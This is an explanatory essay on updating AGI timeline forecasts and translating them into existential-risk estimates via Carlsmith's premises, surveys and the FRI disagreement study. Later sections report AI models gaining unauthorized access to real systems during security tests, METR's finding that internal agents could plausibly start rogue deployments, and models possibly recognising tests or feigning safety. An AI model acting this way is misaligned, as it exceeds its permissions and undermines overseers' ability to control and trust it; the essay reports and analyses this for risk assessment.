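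Productivity statistics are much less useful over so short a period. If growth above 4% in 2028 is 15% likely with strong AGI close and 5% likely otherwise, seeing it would raise the same person's probability to 75%. But growth that high is unlikely either way, and its absence would lower their probability only to 47%. Anyone who waits for the productivity figures before changing their mind about AGI will probably learn of it from another source first.

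## Combining the methods into one forecast

Davidson's base rates imply about a 5% chance of AGI by 2036, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to automate all AI research during 2027. A forecaster who relies on only one of these methods has to be very sure of its assumptions. She can instead weight several models and adjust the weights as evidence comes in.

### Weights that respond to evidence

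Suppose a forecaster has three models. The first uses base rates and gives a 2% chance of AGI by 2030. The second extends trends and gives 25%. The third includes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and it gives 70%. She weights each model by her probability that it is the right one to use. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, her combined forecast is (0.3 × 2%) + (0.5 × 25%) + (0.2 × 70%), or about 27%.

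Evaluators then report that progress at a leading AI company has accelerated sharply. Before the report, the chance of such an acceleration was 1% under the first model, 3% under the second and 20% under the third. She multiplies each model's weight by that model's chance, then divides each product by the total of all three, 0.058, so that the weights add up to 1 again.

| Model | Old weight | Chance it gave the acceleration | Product | New weight |
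|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.3 | 1% | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Trend | 0.5 | 3% | 0.015 | 0.26 |
| Feedback | 0.2 | 20% | 0.040 | 0.69 |

Her forecast is now (0.05 × 2%) + (0.26 × 25%) + (0.69 × 70%), or 55%. It doubled even though each model's forecast for AGI stayed the same. If the report also contains a new data point for the trend model, she should rerun that model and use its new forecast.

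The combined forecast can never go above 70%, the highest figure from any of her models. If she sees evidence that seems to justify 90%, changing the weights won't be enough, and she will have to revise a model.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The 27% is a weighted average of probabilities. Some forecasters instead average log-odds (the logarithms of the odds), which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. That method gives 18% here. As with survey answers, the two methods differ most when one forecast is extreme.

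The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a good case for the simple average when one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which. It also shows that averaging log-odds can give inconsistent answers. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and each of three experts gives a different one 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging their log-odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A forecaster who divides AGI dates into "by 2030", "2031 to 2040" and "later or never" can have the same problem. She could rescale the results, but her probability of AGI by 2030 would then depend on how she had divided the later years.

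Commenters on the essay said that averaging log-odds works better in practice on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. One commenter simulated experts who each looked at the same developing story at a different, unknown time. Experts who looked later tended to give more extreme probabilities, so it helped to give extreme answers more influence. This is a good reason to average log-odds when the forecasts come from well-informed people who have each considered everything they know. But the method fails when forecasts reach 0% or 100%. Adamczewski couldn't use it on the AI Impacts survey because, for nearly every year, many of the curves fitted to respondents' answers were very close to 0% or 100%.

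If experts have separate evidence, averaging their forecasts gives the wrong answer. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, and each finds different evidence that lowers their probability to 25%. Each expert's evidence moves the odds from even to 3 to 1 against. Together, the two pieces of evidence move the odds to 9 to 1 against, so someone who knows about both should be at 10%.

The forecaster's three models make incompatible assumptions about how AI progress works, so she should average their probabilities.

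### A report that may be wrong

So far she has treated the report of an acceleration as certainly true. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it is wrong, and that a wrong report would announce this acceleration 10% of the time whichever model is right. The chance that each model gives to the report is then

(0.7 × its chance of the acceleration) + (0.3 × 10%)

This comes to 3.7% for the base-rate model, 5.1% for the trend model and 17% for the feedback model. The new weights are 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48, and her forecast rises only to 43%.

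A surprising report is more likely than usual to be a mistake. Averaged over her models, a correct report would have shown this acceleration only 5.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a wrong one, so after reading it she should raise the chance that it is wrong from 30% to 42%. Her forecast should therefore be lower than the 47% she would get by adding 70% of the 55% to 30% of the original 27%.

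| What she assumes | AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|
| The report is certainly right | 55% |
| It has a 30% chance of being wrong | 43% |
| The same, but the feedback model had given the acceleration 40% | 51% |
| The same as the 43% case, but a wrong report would say this only 2% of the time | 51% |
| The report is certainly right, but the trend model had given the acceleration 10% | 44% |

Settling her doubts about the report would raise her forecast by 12 points, while doubling the feedback model's probability of the acceleration would raise it by only eight. Checking who wrote a report, what they could see and what they had expected to find can therefore matter as much as reading its conclusions.

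The last row of the table describes a report that is accurate but has a less dramatic explanation. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) offers faster growth in the computing power used for experiments as one such explanation for METR's findings at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but did not rule this out. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. By one model Tadepalli cites, doubling this computing power relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

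Tadepalli also doubts the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them up to 12 times as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power, which Tadepalli calculates equals working about 1.3 times as fast. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful, and the researchers work at a different company. But the figures are so far apart that a forecaster should put little weight on either.

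### When every model is wrong

Models can be wrong too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million. The error could be in the underlying theory, in the way the model applies it or in the arithmetic. Arithmetic mistakes are common even in careful work. The paper cites a sample of articles from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

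The forecaster's weights already allow for one model being wrong and another right, but not for all three being wrong. To allow for that, she can add a fourth entry for a model that nobody has written down. Suppose she gives it a weight of 0.1, shrinks the other weights proportionally, and guesses that under this model AGI by 2030 has a 20% chance and the acceleration a 10% chance. Her forecast then rises from 26% to 49% if the report is certainly right, but only to 40% once she includes the 30% chance that the report is wrong.

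The fourth entry also helps her notice when all her models have failed. Suppose the three models had given the acceleration chances of 0.01%, 0.03% and 0.2%. The ratios between them are the same as before, so without the fourth entry she would get the same weights and the same 55%, even though the acceleration was very unlikely under every model. With the fourth entry, about 95% of the weight moves to the unwritten model. Its 20% is only a guess, so she should then stop calculating and work out what her models left out.

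### Methods that share their evidence

Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. The Metaculus community's median date, for example, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although its criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the people who answer surveys, trade in markets and build models see many of the same benchmark results. Sarma and colleagues, by contrast, describe the methods as independent and say that the shared move strengthens the signal.

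Suppose each of three methods has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are misleading is only 0.8%. If half of each method's 20% comes from the shared risk that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do, that chance is at least 10%.

Naam may have found an error of this kind when he compared estimates from ECI scores with the much shorter tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. The figures from the original *AI 2027* scenario were even further off, at 111 and 114 times the length of those tasks. Someone who compared only the two forecasts would have seen that both expected very long tasks, and might have trusted them more as a result.

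A forecaster can avoid counting evidence twice by listing what each method depends on and updating once for each source. If a new AI model sets a benchmark record and researchers then predict earlier dates for AGI in a survey, the survey should change her forecast only to the extent that the researchers know something the record doesn't show, because her trend model already includes the record. Revenue, use at work and tests that companies can't see in advance are more valuable evidence because they can be accurate when public benchmarks are misleading.

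### Weights from track records

Updating the models' weights already accounts for how well each has forecast. Suppose ten results occurred, and one model had given each a 60% chance while another had given each a 50% chance. If the results were unrelated, the first model's weight relative to the second rises by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. If they all had one cause, it rises by a factor of only about 1.2. Lowering a model's weight again because of its poor record would count the same results twice.

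Forecasters should credit a model only for probabilities it produced before the event, because its author can always adjust it to fit the past. Epoch AI therefore judged its trend curves on data it had not used to fit them.

A forecaster may also have a good record on only one subject. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions mostly held up, but those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. Forecasting when AGI will arrive requires predicting both what AI will be able to do and whether governments will slow it down. Kokotajlo's record is a reason to trust his view on the first, but much less of a reason to trust his view on the second.

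### A procedure for updating

1. **Fix the definition.** Write down what AI must be able to do, by what date, and whether the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows it down. Models that forecast different things can't share an average.
2. **Record a prior.** List the models, their weights and their forecasts, with some weight for a model that nobody has written down.
3. **List observations in advance.** For each one, write down how likely it is under each model, and how likely a report of it is to be wrong.
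4. **Update on a schedule.** A fixed date makes the forecaster consider quiet months as well as exciting ones. She can also name events that would justify an early update. Sarma and colleagues suggest AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research.
5. **Publish the change with reasons.** Separate the effects of news, corrected mistakes and changes to the question.

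People who find likelihoods hard to estimate can start with what they would forecast after the observation. Dividing the odds of that forecast by the odds of today's forecast gives the likelihood ratio. In the example, a move from 27% to 55% implies a ratio of 3.3, and doubt about the report cuts it to 2.0. METR (2025) collected conditional forecasts like these, asking how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress would be if certain things happened. Experts thought the acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical, so the two groups would disagree about what the evidence meant even if they both saw it.

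### The AI Futures Project's updates

The AI Futures Project follows much of this procedure. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* announced a tentative plan for quarterly updates, and it lists the reasons for each change. Some researchers at AI companies kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. The group counts these predictions as slight evidence that coding will be fully automated by 2029, because it would have had good reason to doubt this if nobody at the companies had expected it.

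Publishing the reasons for a forecast makes its mistakes easier to trace. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it estimated that AI would speed up research less before then. METR's report suggests that this lower estimate was a mistake, and readers can see which assumption to re-examine. The model's August version had also given a chance of less than 4% to the acceleration that the group later inferred from METR's report, in effect recording a likelihood in advance.

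The schedule has been less regular than planned. After April, the updates came in August and November, and the November one was a quick response to METR's report. The report was important enough to justify an early update, but people are more likely to publish quickly after alarming news than reassuring news. Tadepalli calls people's reactions to the report "suspiciously asymmetric". He cites Google DeepMind's recent return to the frontier as evidence the other way, since its figures on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. He concedes that Anthropic may still be ahead with models it hasn't released.

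The November update also forecast TED-AI, which depends on more than automating AI research. Tadepalli argues that METR's report contains no evidence about the step from automated research to AI that matches experts at everything, which may require data from other fields. Davidson (2026) addresses a related question in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterward.

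A forecaster can update the two steps separately. Suppose she had estimated a 30% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028 and, if that happened, a 40% chance that TED-AI would follow within a year. Her estimate for both was then 12%. If the report leads her to raise the first estimate to 60% and keep the second at 40%, the chance of both becomes 24%. If she also raises the second to 50%, it becomes 30%.

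Events will soon test one of the group's methods. The simulated futures that Lifland and colleagues matched to METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, while their simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Suppose someone gives the simulations and the simpler methods equal weight, and thinks the simpler methods imply a 95% chance that no such system will exist by the end of February 2027. If none exists by then, the weight on the simulations should fall from 50% to 34%. It should fall by less if a company could have built one secretly.

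## From capability forecasts to estimates of existential risk

A forecaster who has raised her probability of AGI still has to decide how much to raise her estimate of existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. That risk depends on how AGI turns out as well as on when it arrives.

### Timing and danger

The simplest way to connect a capability forecast with a risk estimate is to multiply two probabilities:

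risk by a given year = chance of AGI by then × chance of catastrophe if it arrives by then

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance and thinks it would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. She then sees evidence of faster progress and raises her probability of AGI by 2035 to 60%.

| Her view | AGI by 2035 | Catastrophe if it arrives | Overall risk by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 30% | 10% | 3% |
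| AGI is likelier, and nothing else changes | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| There is also less time to prepare | 60% | 15% | 9% |
| Instead, there is good evidence about safety | 60% | 4% | 2.4% |

In the last row, AGI by 2035 is twice as likely as before, but the overall risk is lower. She can't tell from benchmark scores and time horizons alone which row she is in.

Part of the increase in the other rows is also risk she already expected, but at a later date. Suppose she is 90% sure of AGI by 2100 both before and after the news, and thinks it is 15% likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives by 2035 and 8% likely if it arrives later. The news doubles her estimate of the risk by 2035, from 4.5% to 9%, but raises her estimate for 2100 only from 9.3% to 11.4%. Reporting only the 2035 figure would exaggerate how much more pessimistic she has become.

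The formula also leaves out AI that falls short of AGI but could still do great harm. To include it, she would add the chance that AGI doesn't arrive, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Her 10% is a single guess about several different things. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) splits such a guess into steps. He considers AI that is better than the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. This AI also makes and carries out plans and understands what it could gain from power over people. A system can meet this description without meeting most definitions of AGI.

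He worries that power helps with almost any goal. If developers give such a system slightly wrong goals, it may have a reason to gain power and resist correction, whereas a leaking nuclear plant does not resist cleanup.

Each probability below assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such AI is possible and affordable | 65% | Capability progress |
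| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Capability progress and what customers buy |
| 3. It is much harder to build AI that won't seek power in unintended ways than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | Alignment research and tests |
| 4. Some of the AI in use seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Companies' decisions, incidents and the response to them |
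| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Society's ability to respond, and how far AI surpasses people |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Mostly moral argument |

The probabilities Carlsmith gave his premises in 2021 multiply to 5.1%. Capability progress bears directly on only the first two premises. He doubted the second mainly because collections of specialized tools might do the work without any system that plans. Companies now sell agents that carry out long projects, so someone revising his numbers today might put both premises at 95%. That would raise the product to 8.9%, and certainty about both would raise it only to 9.9%. Anyone who thinks the risk is 30% must also disagree with him about alignment, deployment or society's response.

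His third premise is the hardest to judge. He expects it to be very difficult to build AI that would never seek power, because developers reward behaviour they can measure, and they don't directly control the goals that produce it. But an AI only needs to behave well in the situations it actually meets. Developers can limit its abilities and monitor it, and training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. However, a system might pretend to be safer than it is, or a company might use it despite doubts about its safety because it is so profitable.

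Carlsmith expects smaller failures to serve as warnings before any failure that costs $1 trillion, about as much damage as six Hurricane Katrinas. His fourth premise therefore requires people to respond badly to those warnings. They might do so, because careful developers will feel pressure to keep up with careless ones. The fifth premise requires the failures to continue even after such damage, which he thinks is far from certain.

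Capability progress can also make these later premises more or less likely. A more capable AI would be harder to stop if it sought power, but more capable AIs that people could trust would help them stop it. Faster progress also leaves less time between a warning and the next generation of systems.

### Does multiplying understate the risk?

A common objection to arguments of this kind is that a long list of premises produces a low number almost automatically. If someone is reluctant to assign any premise more than 80%, six premises multiply to at most 26%, and twelve to at most 7%. They could lower their estimate just by splitting each premise in two.

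People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true. In a world where AI has already done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, developers have failed to align it and companies have used it anyway, so society is probably handling the problem badly. A forecaster who accounts for this might raise Carlsmith's fourth probability from 65% to 80% and his fifth from 40% to 60%, which would increase his overall estimate from 5% to 9.5%. Catastrophe could also happen even if some premises were false, for example if someone built dangerous AI out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives.

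Carlsmith accepts that all three problems are real, and says he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his premises exactly. But he replies that some events do require many things to happen, and that a forecaster who guesses the final probability directly may overlook this. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak, as he partly admits, because he already knew the longer version's answer.

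Multiplying can also make the risk look too high. Suppose someone lists five things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gives each a 90% chance. The chance that they all go right is 59%, which implies a 41% risk. A forecaster can list both the conditions for disaster and the conditions for safety. If the first list implies a 5% risk and the second implies 41%, her estimate depends on how she framed the question, and she should find out which probabilities conflict.

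Carlsmith's estimate is unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. By May 2022 it was above 10%. He also had more general doubts about it because his argument describes one very specific way the future could go, and because most of the people he discussed it with were already worried.

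### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Surveys of AI researchers give similar numbers, which are similarly unstable. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10% among other respondents, who were asked about the same outcome only if it happened because people couldn't control advanced AI. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so many of these answers can't have been carefully worked out. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

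The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found a large gap between its two groups:

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2.1% |

People sometimes quote a much higher figure from the tournament, the 20% chance of catastrophe in Longterm Wiki's summary, but that covers all causes, not only AI. The extinction figures also aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because humanity could lose power permanently without dying out. The experts' better short-run record on AI is only a weak reason to prefer their higher estimates of long-term risk.

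### Why worried and sceptical forecasters barely moved

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute investigated the causes of such gaps. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, their estimates don't represent general expert opinion.

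For eight weeks, the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes were unrelated to the arguments they had heard.

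The sceptics and the worried group disagree almost entirely about what would happen after powerful AI arrives. They gave similar chances that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. Dividing each group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by these figures gives a rough chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

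The sceptics expected a long gap between powerful AI and AI that runs the world. Their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

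The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. Learning the answer to one of the best was expected to close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability weren't strong cruxes. The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of harmful power-seeking or to the development of lethal technologies, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research. Neither side thought evidence like the mathematics results of 2026 would matter much, so those results are unlikely to have settled the argument about risk.

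Some of the disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. This group was also more willing to trust arguments with several steps.

A commenter on the study suggested that people who predict a break with history need long arguments because they have to explain why it will happen, while sceptics can point to the past. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that an argument that fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records is probably weak. This is a fair point, but those people earned their records mostly in geopolitics, where slow change is usually a good assumption.

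For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds. Giving weight to this can be sensible, since a well-informed colleague's change of mind is evidence. But it can also stop a whole group from changing its view, because everyone waits for someone else to change first.

### Reassurance that depends on limited ability

Since then, evaluators have begun to look for the kind of evidence the sceptics asked for. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made these deployments very hard to shut down.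 It expected this conclusion to become substantially less reassuring within months.

One of the strongest cruxes in the 2023 study was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. METR's finding is at most a partial yes, but by the sceptics' own account it should still worry them somewhat.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models and so far agreed that the risk was low, but its reasons matter more for a forecast than its verdicts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) cited the models' limited capabilities as part of the case for low risk. In March 2026, METR (2026) judged that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents.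 In May, METR agreed that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, points out that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with "low" for the models of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't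 confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

How much greater capability raises the risk depends on why the risk was low to begin with, as a rough calculation shows. If there is a 10% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic and a 1% chance that an attempt would succeed, the risk is 0.1%. If a later model is no better aligned but has a 30% chance of success, the risk is 3%, thirty times as high. If the original risk had been 0.1% because the model almost never made such attempts, greater ability would matter much less, since the risk can't exceed the chance of an attempt.

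It is also becoming harder to establish that a model's abilities are limited, as Kinniment and colleagues warned in November. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that they might recognize tests more often than it believes. The second possibility would also weaken evidence about alignment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists, as one of the steps towards catastrophe, that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A system that knows this could behave well only in training.

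METR's independence has limits too. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. For the earlier report on four companies, METR let any of them withdraw silently. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its assessment. These arrangements make a public review more likely to be too reassuring than too alarming.

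### Incidents and what they say about alignment

Evidence about how models behave bears more directly on Carlsmith's third premise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

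These cases show that training doesn't reliably stop a capable model from causing harm when harm helps it finish its task. They are weaker evidence of power-seeking, since the models were pursuing goals people had given them and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is somewhat reassuring, but its first, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents, and the wider search relied on Claude to review the transcripts that an initial scan had flagged.

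Suppose a forecaster thinks such incidents were twice as likely if Carlsmith's third premise is true than if it is false. She should then raise her probability for that premise from 40% to 57%. If she assigns 95% to each of the first two premises, her estimate of the overall risk rises from 8.9% to 12.7%. If better alignment methods later persuade her to lower her probability for the third premise to 20%, her estimate of the overall risk will fall to 4.5%, even if AI is far more capable by then.

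The incidents can also serve as the warnings that Carlsmith expected, and the response to them is evidence about his fourth and fifth premises. Anthropic disclosed the cases, changed its practices and arranged for METR to review them. A forecaster should give this response some weight, but one company's response to incidents with limited harm is weak evidence about the way many competing companies and governments would respond to a much more harmful failure.

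### Acting on a small probability

Even an unlikely AI catastrophe is worth guarding against because the loss would be so large, which is the same reason people insure their houses against fire. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, even the sceptics' 0.12% forecast implies an expected 9.6 million deaths. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 study considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

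Whether a particular measure is worthwhile depends on what it costs and how much risk it removes. Suppose a measure removes one hundredth of the risk, whatever the risk is:

| Cost of the measure | Cost per life saved if the risk is 0.12% | Cost per life saved if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | About $100,000 | About $600 |
| $5 trillion | About $52 million | About $310,000 |

US regulators often accept costs of around $10 million for each death that a safety rule prevents. At that rate, the $10 billion measure is worthwhile by either group's estimate, so the sceptics and the worried group could both support it without settling their disagreement. The $5 trillion measure is worthwhile only if the worried group's estimate is more accurate.

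Critics object that probabilities like these are too speculative to guide policy. Nobody can check them against a record of past cases, and Carlsmith's estimate shifted tenfold with his mood. Multiplying such a number by eight billion lives can seem to justify almost anything. A government that restricts a technology on this basis imposes real burdens, including delayed medical advances, on people who may reasonably reject the estimate.

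Carlsmith replies that people's actions amount to bets about the future even when they state no forecast. A government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were low or nothing useful could be done about it. This is a good argument against treating a refusal to estimate the risk as neutral, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable.

The objection is most convincing when it applies to the effect of a measure rather than the size of the risk. The "one hundredth" in the example is at least as speculative as the 0.12%, and the measure might even make things worse. If a rule slowed down only the most careful company, for example, less careful ones might take the lead. When a forecaster can't say whether a measure would raise or lower the risk, the number of lives at stake doesn't help decide whether to adopt it, however large that number is.

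Some measures, such as secure testing environments and outside reviews of AI companies, depend less on these guesses because they are useful even if the main danger turns out to be ordinary accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case for making society resilient instead of relying on predictions. For more expensive measures, a government could decide in advance what evidence would trigger them, such as a finding that rogue agents could survive a serious attempt to shut them down. It would have to set the trigger well below the point of real danger, because evaluators may learn of a new ability months after a company has begun to use it.
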